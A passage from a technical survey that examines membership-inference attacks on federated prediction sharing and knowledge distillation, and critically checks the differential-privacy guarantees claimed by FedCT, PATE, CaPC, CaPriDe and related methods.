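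Most of these results don't transfer directly to prediction sharing. The students trained on part of the teacher's own data, whereas a shared set should contain no private records. The teachers also had only random facts to learn, while a hospital's model mostly learns real patterns. Someone who recovered a memorized label would learn only the diagnosis recorded for a scan they already had.

The algebra for linear models does transfer, because it works for any inputs, whether or not the teacher trained on them. Suppose a hospital predicts readmission with logistic regression from 50 laboratory values. The model has 50 weights and one constant. Anyone who has its exact logits or unrounded probabilities for 51 sufficiently varied shared records can calculate all 51 parameters, which makes every attack that needs them possible again.

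### Language models distilled on separate text

Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues tested six ways of distilling language models in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation* (2025). The teachers were GPT-2 XL, OPT-2.7B and LLAMA2-7B. The researchers split a collection of 11,000 written instructions with answers into two halves, trained each teacher on one half and distilled it with the other. The halves had no records in common but came from the same collection, so the second half resembles a well-matched shared set. The researchers then ran seven membership attacks on the students to try to identify the teacher's training records.

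No method prevented leakage. The area under the ROC curve reached 83% for the leakiest method and 64% for the safest. But the results look very different on the strict measure, the share of members found at a 1% false positive rate. The table gives this share averaged over the attacks and, for students, also over model sizes and distillation methods.

| Model family | Teacher | Students |
|---|---|---|
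| GPT-2 | 18% | 1.6% |
| OPT | 37% | 1.8% |

Guessing would find 1%, so distillation removed most of the leakage that allows confident identification. These figures are averages, and the best attack on the student that leaked most did better. Students trained on text the teacher had written leaked more than others at low false positive rates, probably because the teacher sometimes repeated its private data. Smaller students leaked less but were less useful.

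Zhang and colleagues also checked whether students could continue a private text word for word. They report in their introduction that students memorize 11.35% of the samples that the teacher memorizes. In their detailed results, however, this figure is the share of samples for which student and teacher reproduced the same number of tokens, so it is not a rate of complete copying.

The experiment fits prediction sharing fairly well because the student never trains on the teacher's records. Its attacker corresponds to an outsider or another participant who holds a model trained on someone's predictions. With ten hospitals, though, each model learns from a consensus of ten teachers, which should weaken the traces of any one hospital's records. The server is better placed than these attackers to learn about one hospital's records because it has each hospital's separate predictions.

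### Students trained on the teacher's own text

Two other language-model studies seem to contradict each other, and both use a setting that differs from prediction sharing. In *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a large teacher, a small student and a baseline the same size as the student on the same million web texts. The student learned from the teacher's soft labels and the baseline from the texts alone. A text counted as memorized if a model, given 50 tokens of it, continued with exactly the next 50. The teacher had memorized 0.33% of the texts, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

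The teacher had memorized 1,955 texts that the baseline had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. When the student was trained on text generated by the teacher instead of soft labels, it inherited 50. Borkar and colleagues also repeated the distillation with the same teacher after removing the 706 texts that the first student had memorized. The new student memorized only four texts, none of which the first student had memorized. This test is the most relevant to prediction sharing because the teacher was trained on the removed texts and the new student was not. It suggests that soft labels on other texts rarely transfer word-for-word memorization. However, a model can reveal that a record was in the training data even if it cannot reproduce the record.

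*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) compared 12 published teacher-student pairs and concluded that students protect members less well than their teachers do. But the attacks' overall accuracy was similar for both. An attack that finds more members at the same overall accuracy must also mislabel more non-members as members, so the attacks may have labelled more records as members when run on students. The comparison also treats the teacher's training data as the student's, and takes its non-members from datasets published later, which an attack might recognise by their newer content.

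### Private answers shown to the teacher

In on-policy distillation, a newer method, the student generates its own answers to training questions and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each next token. The teacher may also see a private reference answer that the student never sees, such as a doctor's confidential notes on a case. In *Leaky Students*, Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the student can be used to identify which questions and reference answers were part of this training.

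The attacker already has a question and its reference answer. It has the student write eight answers, then compares the student's probability for each token with the highest probability from eight reference models trained without that record. A token counts as evidence of membership if the student's probability is higher. Across 15 students in mathematics, medicine and programming, the area under the ROC curve averaged 87.5%, compared with 61.4% for the best earlier attack on each student. At a 1% false positive rate, the new attack found between 21% and 74% of members, with the highest figure for a medical model. A version that used only the student's text, without probabilities, still found between 8% and 41%.

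Training with differential privacy, at an $\varepsilon$ of about 8, cut the share of members found to between 1.4% and 2.7%. It also removed most of the benefit of distillation. On medical questions, the student's accuracy gain fell from 3.98 points to 0.04.

These percentages don't carry over to prediction sharing. Lu and colleagues looked for records used during distillation, not records from the teacher's earlier training, and their student had trained on the private questions. In prediction sharing, participants train on one another's predictions only for shared examples. A similar risk would arise if a hospital consulted private notes while labeling those examples, because its predictions would then depend partly on the notes. Zhang and colleagues' low figures may understate the leakage, since attacks designed for ordinary training missed most of what the newer attacks found in on-policy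 distillation. Nobody has yet designed an attack specifically for language models that exchange predictions on a shared set.

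## Sharing only the top label

Because soft labels carry so much information about the private data, participants could send only hard labels. Abourayya and colleagues built FedCT (federated co-training) on this idea. It is named after co-training, a 1998 method in which two classifiers labeled web pages for each other.

### How FedCT works

FedCT follows the usual steps for sharing predictions through a server, but each hospital sends only the top class for each scan in the shared set. The server labels each scan by majority vote. As in Cronus, the hospitals then train on both their private scans and the labeled shared scans. They send new labels after a fixed number of training rounds.

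Abourayya and colleagues prove that the consensus labels eventually stop changing. If every model fits its training data perfectly, the models reproduce the consensus labels in the next vote, so the result stays the same. If the fit is imperfect, a label can change only when about half of the participants or more fail to reproduce it. For example, if five participants each reproduce 95% of the labels and make mistakes independently, three or more will fail on the same example only about 12 times in 10,000.

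Changes become rarer as the models fit better. If each model reproduces at least a share $1 - c/t$ of the labels in round $t$, for some constant $c$, the probability that any label changes after round $t_0$ is at most

$$\delta \le |U|\,(4c)^{m/2} \sum_{t > t_0} t^{-m/2}$$

where $m$ is the number of participants and $|U|$ the number of shared examples. With three or more participants the sum is finite, and it approaches zero as $t_0$ grows. For small groups this takes a long time. With five participants, 10,000 shared examples and $c = 1$, the bound drops below 5% only after about 26,000 rounds. The more favourable figures that Abourayya and colleagues give for five participants leave out the factor $|U|$. The proof also assumes independent mistakes, and labels that have stopped changing can still be wrong.

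### Models without parameters to average

A decision tree classifies a patient through a series of yes-or-no questions. One hospital's tree may start with the patient's age and another's with blood pressure, so the two can't be sensibly averaged. Sharing hard labels avoids this problem because any classifier can produce them and learn from them. Soft labels are less convenient because the usual training methods for decision trees require one class per example.

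Abourayya and colleagues tested FedCT with decision trees, random forests, rule ensembles and XGBoost (a method that adds up many small trees) on five tabular datasets. In all 20 combinations, FedCT came within 6 percentage points of the same kind of model trained on everyone's pooled data. Participants can also use different kinds of model. On measurements of breast cells, a group using a mix of all four reached 95% accuracy, compared with 94% when everyone used XGBoost.

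### Weights, soft labels and hard labels compared

The main experiment compares the three kinds of message on five image datasets, each split randomly among five participants. The soft-label method is distributed distillation, by Bistritz and colleagues. The table gives accuracy in percent and the area under the ROC curve for membership inference, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Data | Accuracy alone | Accuracy, weights | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, hard labels | Attack, weights | Attack, soft labels | Attack, hard labels |
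|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73 | 77 | 70 | 77 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Clothing | 79 | 83 | 82 | 84 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Chest X-rays | 68 | 74 | 78 | 78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Brain MRI | 42 | 66 | 68 | 64 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| House numbers | 76 | 91 | 73 | 91 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.53 |

Hard labels had the lowest attack score on every collection and gave about the same accuracy as averaged weights. The small differences on brain MRI mean little, because the test set had only 53 scans, so one scan changes the accuracy by almost 2 percentage points.

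Unlike federated averaging, FedCT also trains on the shared images, but this advantage seems small. When Abourayya and colleagues gave federated averaging the 10,000 shared CIFAR-10 images with correct labels, its accuracy rose only from 77% to 78%.

The soft-label method's accuracy in this comparison is harder to trust. It did worse than training alone on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, whereas all three soft-label designs that Shi and colleagues tested clearly beat training alone. The version used here may have had poor settings. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, FedCT reached 51% accuracy and FedMD, which shares soft labels, reached 50%.

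The attack scores for weights and labels come from attackers with different amounts of access. An attacker with the weights can test the model any number of times, so Abourayya and colleagues allowed it 500 runs. Against soft and hard labels, the attacker sent the participants a forged shared set and saw their predictions only once, although the server would receive new labels about 300 times during training in the CIFAR-10 test and about 2,000 times in the test on house numbers. The comparison between soft and hard labels is fairer because both attackers saw predictions once, and hard labels lowered the score from about 0.6 to about 0.52.

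### Skewed labels and the 90% majority

Majority votes do badly when most participants have never seen an example's true class. Abourayya and colleagues therefore also tried a qualified majority, in which a shared example gets a consensus label only if at least 90% of the participants agree on the label. Other examples stay out of training until the next vote. The table gives accuracy in percent on clothing images with ten participants.

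| Label skew | Simple majority | 90% majority | Soft labels | Federated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the data mild (alpha = 100), half medium (alpha = 2) | 79.8 | 79.7 | 76.8 | 81.5 |
| Half mild (alpha = 100), half extreme (alpha = 0.01) | 79.1 | 78.1 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| All extreme (alpha = 0.01) | 62.5 | 73.6 | 55.8 | 73.5 |

Under extreme skew, the 90% rule raised accuracy by 11 points, to the level of federated averaging. It discarded most of the shared images at first, but the labels of the rest were much more reliable. After a few exchanges, the participants had learned enough from these images to agree on almost all the others. With less skew, the simple majority was already right most of the time, and discarding images slightly lowered accuracy. Like the simple majority, the 90% rule works with secure aggregation.

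These results say nothing about privacy under skew, because the membership attacks targeted only participants with similar mixes of classes.

### Unrelated shared images

FedCT depends on a well-matched shared set. With 8,500 shared images, participants training on CIFAR-10 reached the following accuracies:

| Shared images | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, same mix of classes | 77 |
| CIFAR-10, uneven mix (alpha = 1) | 74 |
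| CIFAR-10, more uneven mix (alpha = 0.5) | 72 |
| Related classes from CIFAR-100, such as wolves and foxes for dogs | 71 |
| Random images from CIFAR-100 | 65 |

Abourayya and colleagues say accuracy remains high even with very different images. But participants who trained alone on CIFAR-10 reached 73% in the main experiment, so with unrelated images they would probably have done better without FedCT. Participants who share hard labels have to assign a photograph of a chair to one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and they then train on that label as if it were correct. A soft label could at least show that no class fits well. In Shi and colleagues' tests, soft labels on CIFAR-100 images still helped participants considerably.

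The amount of shared data seems less of a problem. On chest X-rays, with 100 private training images, 100 shared images were enough to match federated averaging, and 1,000 nearly matched training on pooled data.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2

Early consensus labels are often poor because the models have had little training. Abourayya and colleagues therefore expected FedCT to do better with a language model already trained on a lot of text. They had ten participants adapt the smallest GPT-2 to classify the sentiment of film reviews and tweets. FedCT reached 73% on the reviews and 65% on the tweets, compared with 59% and 61% for federated averaging.

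The gain on reviews is large, but the test was small. Each participant had 145 private reviews, and the shared set and test set had 150 reviews each. Federated averaging also did unusually badly, since guessing would be right about half the time on a task with two classes. The tweet test was larger, with 1,000 test examples, and showed a smaller gain. Both tests were on classification, so they don't show whether hard labels would work for a model that writes text. Neither test included a membership attack on GPT-2.

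### What an average score hides

In a post for the Lamarr Institute, a German AI research centre, Michael Kamp, one of FedCT's designers, called its near-chance attack scores "decisive" for hospitals. But Abourayya and colleagues concede in the published paper that their scores can misjudge the actual risk, particularly for the most vulnerable records.

As in Carlini and colleagues' hypothetical example, an average can hide the fact that a few people are completely exposed. An attack that identifies 40 of 1,000 patients with certainty and guesses about the rest would also score 0.52.

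The concession refers to *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, in which Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr measured the risk for each CIFAR-10 photograph separately. They used 20,000 models, each trained on a random half of the dataset. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio attack found 4% of members overall, but it detected the membership of the most exposed photograph 99.9% of the time. Averaging even the strict measure over a whole dataset can therefore hide a badly exposed record.

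The most exposed photographs had wrong labels, ambiguous contents or unusual scenes, such as a boat on land. Wrong labels are particularly relevant to FedCT because a single hard label can be enough to reveal that a mislabelled example was in the training data. If a hospital has labelled a healthy scan as a tumour and its model has memorized the mistake, the model outputs "tumour" for that scan, while almost any model that never trained on it outputs "healthy".

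Aerni and colleagues tested HAMP, a defence that resembles sharing hard labels. It replaces a model's probabilities with random ones that keep only the order of the classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the standard attack found 2.1% of members. An attack that checked only whether the top label was right, for 18 shifted or mirrored versions of each image, found almost three times as many. Aerni and colleagues recommend testing defences on deliberately mislabeled records, which they call canaries. When they tested HAMP and two other defences this way, the attacks found between about 30% and 70% of the canaries. HAMP also changes the training to reduce memorization, so hard labels from an ordinary model could reveal more.

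### Attacks that need only labels

The simplest label-only attack calls a record a member if the model labels it correctly. Its average accuracy depends on the gap between the model's accuracy on training data and on new data:

$$\frac12 + \frac{a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{new}}}{2}$$

For an attack with a single yes-or-no answer, the area under the ROC curve has the same value, which allows a check on the FedCT results. If a CIFAR-10 model classified 77% of new images and all its private images correctly, this attack would score 0.615. The reported 0.52 corresponds to only 81% accuracy on the private images. If the models fitted those images better, the attack on FedCT missed information that the labels contained. Decision trees could leak more, because a fully grown tree classifies almost all its training records correctly.

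Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, showed how to get much more from labels. Their attacks change the suspected record slightly and observe when the label changes. Models tend to be more confident about training records, and a confident prediction usually survives larger changes. For logistic regression this link is exact. If the model gives one of two classes the probability $p$, the record's distance from the point where the label changes is

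$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\,\left|\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

where $w$ stands for the model's weights. Anyone who can measure this distance learns as much as from the probability itself. For neural networks the link is only approximate, but it is close enough for the attack to work.

Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried three kinds of change: shifting or rotating images, adding random noise, and searching step by step for the smallest change that altered the label. The table compares the average accuracy, in percent, of the best of these attacks, the simple attack, and an attack that uses all the probabilities.

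| Data | Correct or incorrect label | All probabilities | Best label-only attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 83.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| Handwritten digits | 53.2 | 55.7 | 58.7 |
| Shopping records | 67.1 | 86.1 | 87.4 |
| Texas hospital stays | 73.9 | 84.0 | 80.3 |
| Visited locations | 72.1 | 92.6 | 89.2 |

Hiding the probabilities therefore gave little protection against an attacker who could ask for many labels. The models had small training sets and overfitted strongly, so the percentages would be lower for many other models. The comparison between attackers still holds.

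Whether these attacks work against FedCT depends on who controls the shared set. Abourayya and colleagues assume an attack in which the server can forge it. The server could then include the suspected scan and eight shifted copies, which would be hard to notice among 10,000 images. It could also send a few hundred noisy copies at once. The step-by-step search is less practical because it takes about 2,500 labels and each query depends on earlier answers, so the server would have to spread the search over many exchanges while the model kept changing.

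*OSLO* (2024) notes that earlier label-only attacks usually need many queries and find few members at low false positive rates. It proposes an attack that needs only one query, so a limit on altered copies might not be enough to stop it.

A properly fixed shared set would prevent all these queries, but a hard label for a shared scan can still leak information about a similar private one. Aerni and colleagues found this kind of leak in SELENA, a defence that trains its final model on each record using only predictions from models that never saw that record. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, their attack identified 13.8% of mislabeled canaries, but 52.7% when the training data could also include a near-duplicate of each canary. Predictions for the duplicate had passed the wrong label to the final model. In FedCT, a shared scan that closely resembles a mislabeled private one could receive the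 same wrong label and reveal that the private scan was in the training data.

Hard labels probably don't hide a hospital's label mix either, since a server could count the labels instead of averaging the probabilities.

### Adding noise to the labels

Abourayya and colleagues also designed a differentially private version of FedCT. Each participant writes each label as a row of bits, with a 1 for the predicted class and a 0 for every other, and flips some bits at random before sending them. The flips follow the XOR mechanism that Ji, Li and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Differentially Private Binary- and Matrix-Valued Data Query*.

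The necessary noise depends on the sensitivity $s$, the largest number of bits that can change when one private record changes. In the simplest case, each bit flips independently with probability $p$, and

$$\varepsilon = s \log\frac{1-p}{p}$$

Ji and colleagues define $s$ as the maximum over all pairs of datasets that differ in one record. This is essential, because a guarantee has to cover the unusual records too. FedCT's bound is weaker. For $n$ shared examples it is

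$$s \le \left\lceil n\beta + P\sqrt{n\beta(1-\beta)} + \frac{P^2}{3}\right\rceil$$

where $\beta$ measures how much a model's loss on a training record rises, on average, when another record replaces it. $P$ depends on how certain the bound should be and is about 1.64 for 95%. With 50,000 shared examples and $\beta = 0.01$, the result is 538.

$\beta$ is an average over random datasets, so a few records can have a much larger effect than the formula allows. The proof also treats changes to different shared examples as independent, although one private scan is likely to affect the labels of many similar scans together. The bound holds only with high probability, so it can't support the strict guarantee with $\delta = 0$ that Abourayya and colleagues state.

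For neural networks, the known bounds on $\beta$ are too loose to be useful. In the test on clothing images, Abourayya and colleagues therefore estimated the sensitivity by comparing one participant's training set with 100 others that each differed from it in one record. The largest change was about 3,000 bits. They cite *Pain-Free Random Differential Privacy with Sensitivity Sampling* (Rubinstein and Aldà, 2017) for this approach, but the method in that paper guarantees only "random differential privacy", which covers likely pairs of datasets instead of all pairs. If 100 random changes stay below some limit, one can be 95% confident only that at most about 3% of all such changes exceed it. The exceptions are probably the unusual records that most need protection. Rubinstein and Aldà also draw new datasets from a source that isn't sensitive, whereas Abourayya and colleagues varied a single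 private dataset, so their estimate may not hold for another participant and could itself reveal something about the data.

They acknowledge that the sensitivity could be higher and give 50,000, the number of shared examples, as the worst case. The correct worst case is 100,000, because each changed label changes two bits. If a label changes from "shirt" to "coat", one bit changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The formula for $\beta$ has the same problem, since it counts changed labels instead of bits.

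The stated $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 also covers only one exchange. With 20,000 training rounds and an exchange every 50 rounds, participants in the clothing test send labels 400 times. For the same noise, simple addition gives:

| Assumed sensitivity | $\varepsilon$ per exchange | $\varepsilon$ over 400 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 bits, the estimate | 0.1 | 40 |
| 50,000 bits, the stated worst case | 1.67 | 667 |
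| 100,000 bits, the actual worst case | 3.33 | 1,333 |

More exact accounting lowers the privacy bound from 40 to about 14, with a $\delta$ of 0.00001, but this is still too high to rule out a successful attack at a 1% false positive rate.

The main experiment also includes federated averaging with noise, again at a stated $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. Attacks on it scored between 0.62 and 0.71. If that $\varepsilon$ covered everything the attacker saw, the scores could be at most about 0.525. The stated value can't cover the whole training run, so the experiment doesn't compare the two methods at equal privacy.

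The private version's accuracy also seems too high for the amount of noise it should need. On clothing images it was 80%, compared with 84% without noise and 79% for training alone. Abourayya and colleagues suggest that the majority vote absorbs the noise, since a consensus label changes only if random flips alter several participants' votes. This works for moderate noise. But with a sensitivity of 3,000 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, each bit would have to flip with a probability of 49.999%, so the server would receive almost random bits.

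The XOR mechanism can also make flips depend on one another, but this doesn't solve the problem. Two sets of 50,000 labels differ in at most 100,000 bits, which is 34 steps of up to 3,000 bits each. If the noise limits the effect of each step to a factor of $e^{0.1}$, a participant's message can be at most $e^{3.4}$, or about 30, times more likely under one set of labels than under any other. The message therefore contains less than five bits of information about all 50,000 labels. Participants would be training on 50,000 almost randomly labeled images, which should have made their models worse than if they had trained alone. The noise in the experiment was probably much weaker than the stated $\varepsilon$ requires. If each bit flipped independently with 10% probability, the estimated sensitivity would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 6,600 per exchange.

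## Guarantees from noise, voting and encryption

Differential privacy limits every attack, including future ones, but only if a participant knows the most that one record could change everything it sends and adds enough randomness to hide a change of that size. The private version of FedCT doesn't meet the first condition because it uses only an estimate of that maximum change. FedLP, the defence that disturbs one logit, doesn't calculate it at all.

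If hospitals add the noise during training, it protects the model itself and therefore every prediction the model makes. Noise added to the predictions protects only what a hospital sends, and it has to be very large because nobody can usefully limit how much one record changes a neural network's outputs. Noise added to a vote can be smaller, because each hospital has only one vote, however much a record changes its model.

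### One record, one vote

Papernot and colleagues built their method PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) on this limit. Each teacher model trains on its own part of the sensitive data. The teachers then vote on the label of each public example, and the data's owner releases only the winner of a noisy count:

$$\text{label} = \arg\max_c \left\{ n_c + \mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma) \right\}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, and $\mathrm{Lap}(1/\gamma)$ is Laplace noise with an average magnitude of $1/\gamma$. Each record belongs to only one part, so it helps train only one teacher and can move at most one vote from one class to another. Each released label therefore satisfies differential privacy with $\varepsilon = 2\gamma$ and $\delta = 0$.

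Suppose 100 hospitals act as the teachers and split 90 to 10 between "tumour" and "healthy". With $\gamma = 0.05$, the noise on each count averages 20 votes, and each label costs an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1. If the leading class is ahead by $g$ votes, the noise makes it lose with probability

$$\frac{2+\gamma g}{4\,e^{\gamma g}}$$

For a lead of 80, this probability is 2.7%. If one patient's record switches a hospital's vote, the lead shrinks to 78 and the probability rises to 3.0%. Someone who sees the label "healthy" learns almost nothing about that patient, because the label is only 1.09 times as likely with the switched vote as without it.

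Five hospitals can't hide behind the same noise and still get useful labels:

| Hospitals | Votes | Average noise per count | Leading class loses | $\varepsilon$ per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90–10 | 20 | 2.7% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5–0 | 20 | 43.8% | 0.1 |
| 5 | 5–0 | 1.25 | 2.7% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 3–2 | 1.25 | 31.5% | 1.6 |

With noise of 20 votes, even five hospitals that all agree get labels little better than coin tosses. Bringing the error back to 2.7% requires cutting the noise to 1.25 votes, which raises $\varepsilon$ sixteenfold. Adding up $\varepsilon$ over 100 such labels gives a total of 160, and the labels are still poor whenever the hospitals disagree.

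The calculation assumes that a record could change a teacher in any way. When each hospital has a single vote, the guarantee therefore covers all of that hospital's records together, which is more than most methods offer. But a patient treated at two hospitals can affect two votes, so $\varepsilon$ doubles for that patient.

### How repeated questions use up the budget

Every label costs some privacy. For $T$ labels, a standard formula gives a lower total than simple addition if one accepts a small $\delta$:

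$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = 4T\gamma^2 + 2\gamma\sqrt{2T\ln(1/\delta)}$$

Papernot and colleagues lower the total further by accounting for the actual votes. If 250 teachers agree unanimously on one of two classes, noise of this size reverses the result about once in 74,000 times. Changing one vote hardly affects that probability, so such labels add almost nothing to the total. The table compares the three ways of calculating the total for 250 teachers and $\gamma = 0.05$.

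| Data | Labels | $\varepsilon$, simple addition | $\varepsilon$, formula | $\varepsilon$, from the votes | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 | 10 | 5.8 | 2.04 | 98.00% | 99.18% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 100 | 25 | 8.03 | 98.10% | 99.18% |
| House numbers | 500 | 50 | 17 | 5.04 | 82.72% | 92.80% |
| House numbers | 1,000 | 100 | 27 | 8.19 | 90.66% | 92.80% |

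The lowest totals depend on the votes, and therefore on the private data, so publishing them could itself reveal something about that data. Papernot and colleagues describe how to add noise to the total before publishing it, but the figures they report do not include this noise.

The digit student needed only 100 labels because it also learned from thousands of unlabeled images. It reached 98.00% accuracy, while the noisy votes were right 93.18% of the time. Papernot and colleagues warn that this may work less well for medical data, where the classes may be less distinct in the images.

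Once the student has its labels, anyone can use it without further privacy loss. With repeated prediction sharing, the loss grows each round. If the hospitals label 5,000 shared scans in each of 20 rounds, they label 100,000 examples in total, and the formula gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 1,150 for the same noise and a $\delta$ of 0.00001. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to 1 would take noise averaging about 3,160 votes. About 12,600 hospitals would then have to agree unanimously to keep the error at 2.7%. Calculating the privacy loss from the actual votes could reduce these numbers, but the simplest remedy is to request far fewer labels.

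### Encrypted questions and a privacy guardian

In PATE, one trusted party holds all the data, sees the votes and adds the noise. Hospitals that won't pool their data need another way to do this. Choquette-Choo, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *CaPC Learning*, combine PATE's noisy vote with encryption. Their protocol also encrypts the question, so a hospital can ask about its own patients' scans and the group doesn't need a shared set. For each scan:

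1. The asking hospital encrypts the scan and sends it to the others.
2. Each answering hospital runs its model on the encrypted scan. A joint calculation turns the result into a vote and splits the vote into two random-looking numbers per class, called shares. Each side gets one share.
3. The answering hospitals send their shares to a "privacy guardian", which adds them up and adds noise. The asking hospital adds up its own shares.
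4. The guardian and the asking hospital run a second joint calculation, which combines the two totals and gives the asking hospital only the winning class.

Suppose three hospitals answer and two of them vote "tumour", so the votes for that class are 1, 1 and 0. The asking hospital might get the shares 7, −3 and 5, which add up to 9, while the guardian gets −6, 4 and −5, which add up to −7. Neither total alone reveals the count. If the guardian adds noise of 0.6, the combined count for "tumour" is 2.6 instead of the true 2, and the joint calculation doesn't reveal even this noisy count.

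The encryption hides the scan, the models and the votes, but it doesn't limit what the final label reveals. Suppose the label would change from "tumour" to "healthy" if one patient's record were missing from the training data. Without noise, an attacker who knew this could learn from the label "tumour" that the record was used.

The protocol depends heavily on the guardian, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues assume follows the rules and doesn't collude with anyone. The guardian receives each answering hospital's share separately. If it colluded with the asking hospital, the two could add matching shares and recover every hospital's exact vote, so the noise would protect nobody.

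Collusion among hospitals does less damage. The scans and models stay confidential, but Choquette-Choo and colleagues say that $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of colluders, so five colluders could raise an $\varepsilon$ of 2 to 10. This estimate seems too cautious for a single label, because an honest hospital's record still changes only one vote. It is realistic if the colluders pool the labels each has obtained, because the privacy losses from those labels add up.

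In the main tests, three hospitals asked about 550 questions each. On house numbers, with 250 participants, their accuracy rose by 1.92 percentage points at an $\varepsilon$ of 2. On CIFAR-10, with 50 participants, it rose by 4.09 points, but at an $\varepsilon$ of 20, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. When some CIFAR-10 classes were scarce in the training data, the average accuracy per class improved by up to 9.94 points. The next table shows how the number of participants affected results on house numbers.

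| Participants | Gain in accuracy (points) | $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.62 | 3.50 |
| 200 | 1.45 | 3.32 |
| 250 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 300 | 3.07 | 2.40 |
| 400 | 3.87 | 1.91 |

Larger groups gained more accuracy and had stronger privacy guarantees. But part of the accuracy gain occurred because the total amount of data was fixed, so each participant in a larger group started with less data and a weaker model, which had more room to improve.

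Choquette-Choo and colleagues acknowledge that needing 50 participants is a limitation. They suggest that a small group could create virtual participants if each hospital trained several models on separate parts of its data. Five hospitals with 20 models each would have 100 votes. But a hospital with 60 scans would have to train each model on three of them. The guarantee would also cover single records instead of a hospital's whole collection.

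Computing on encrypted scans is also slow. One prediction from a small network took 14 to 29 seconds at the two lower security settings, while all the later steps took about 0.15 seconds in total. At 14 seconds each, 550 questions would occupy every answering hospital for about two hours, and the 100,000 labels in the earlier example would take 16 days.

### Encryption without a guardian

*CaPriDe Learning* (Tastan and Nandakumar, 2023) removes the guardian. Each participant encrypts its training images and publishes them once, without labels. The others run their models on the encrypted images and obtain encrypted logits. Only the owner of the images has the key, but it never receives these logits because it could use them to copy the other models.

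Instead, each peer calculates one number from the encrypted logits, and the owner decrypts only that. If $p_j$ stands for the owner's own probabilities for image $j$, which it also sends in encrypted form, and $z_j$ for the peer's logits, the number is

$$\sum_j \frac{p_j \cdot z_j}{T}$$

The owner subtracts the total from a term that it can calculate alone. It then trains its model to reduce the result, which approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions. Participants can add noise to the total if they also want differential privacy.

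Tastan and Nandakumar argue that the total is private because the owner can't work out the peer's logits for single images from a sum over all the images. This is plausible for an honest owner with many images, but it isn't a guarantee. A dishonest owner could send a 1 for one class of one image and zeros everywhere else. The sum would then be the peer's logit for that class and image, divided by $T$. The peer couldn't notice, because it sees only encrypted numbers. Tastan and Nandakumar suggest that peers can use a random subset of the images in each round, but this would make the attack fail only some of the time.

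The single total also isn't enough to train on. To improve its model, the owner has to know which way to move each prediction, and this depends on the peer's logits for each image. A working system would have to disclose more than the total or estimate the direction from many totals. Tastan and Nandakumar name slow computation, poor scaling to large groups and restrictions on the network's design as the main limitations.

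### Noise on the predictions

Hospitals that add noise to their own predictions need neither a guardian nor encrypted computation, but the noise needed can be far larger than the predictions themselves. In *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*, Sun and Lyu (2021) calculated that FedMD would need noise with a standard deviation between about 10,000 and 10 million to reach the small values of $\varepsilon$ they aimed at. Logits are usually well below 100. They didn't report the resulting accuracies because the models performed close to guessing.

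Gong and colleagues used far less noise and gave no $\varepsilon$. In their method, FedKD, participants finish training alone and then predict each shared example once. The server rounds the logits to 200 levels, averages them and adds Laplace noise with an average size of 1. A central model then trains on the result, with no further exchange. On CIFAR-10 with mild label skew, this model reached 80.98% accuracy, about the same as FedMD after many rounds (80.37%). With strong skew, it did worse than FedMD (65.46% against 69.23%).

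Limiting the exchange to one round is the more convincing protection because an attacker gets only a single set of predictions. It reduced accuracy only slightly. Accuracy rose by just 0.9 points when participants predicted 50 altered versions of each image instead of one.

The noise itself gives no useful guarantee. If logits range from −10 to 10 and 20 participants have equal weight, one record could in the worst case shift an averaged logit by 1, which gives an $\varepsilon$ of 1 at this noise level. Simple addition over ten logits for each of 50,000 shared images gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 500,000. A real record would have a much smaller effect, but nobody has proved a tighter bound.

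Gong and colleagues' formula also adds the noise to the average, so a server that computes the average sees each participant's logits without noise. The server weights participants by how many training examples of each class they have. If it calculates these weights itself, it needs every participant's exact label mix and doesn't have to estimate it with an attack.

### Privacy from leaving records out

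Sun and Lyu's own proposal, FedMD-NFDP, uses no noise. Each participant draws $k$ records at random from its $n$ private records before training begins. It then uses only those records in every round. If it puts each record back before drawing the next, they claim $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy with

$$\varepsilon = k\ln\frac{n+1}{n}, \qquad \delta = 1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^k$$

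$\delta$ is the chance that a given record is drawn at least once. Each draw misses it with probability $(n-1)/n$, so all $k$ draws miss it with probability $((n-1)/n)^k$. $\varepsilon$ covers the cases where the record is not drawn. A particular sequence of $k$ records has probability $1/n^k$ when the hospital has $n$ records and $1/(n+1)^k$ when it has one more. $\varepsilon$ is the logarithm of the ratio between them, $((n+1)/n)^k$.

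Sun and Lyu tested this with ten participants on handwritten letters and on photographs:

| Private data | Records held | Records drawn | Stated $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 2,880 | 16 | 0.0027 | 0.0062 | 80.64% |
| | | 60 | 0.0090 | 0.0206 | 88.06% |
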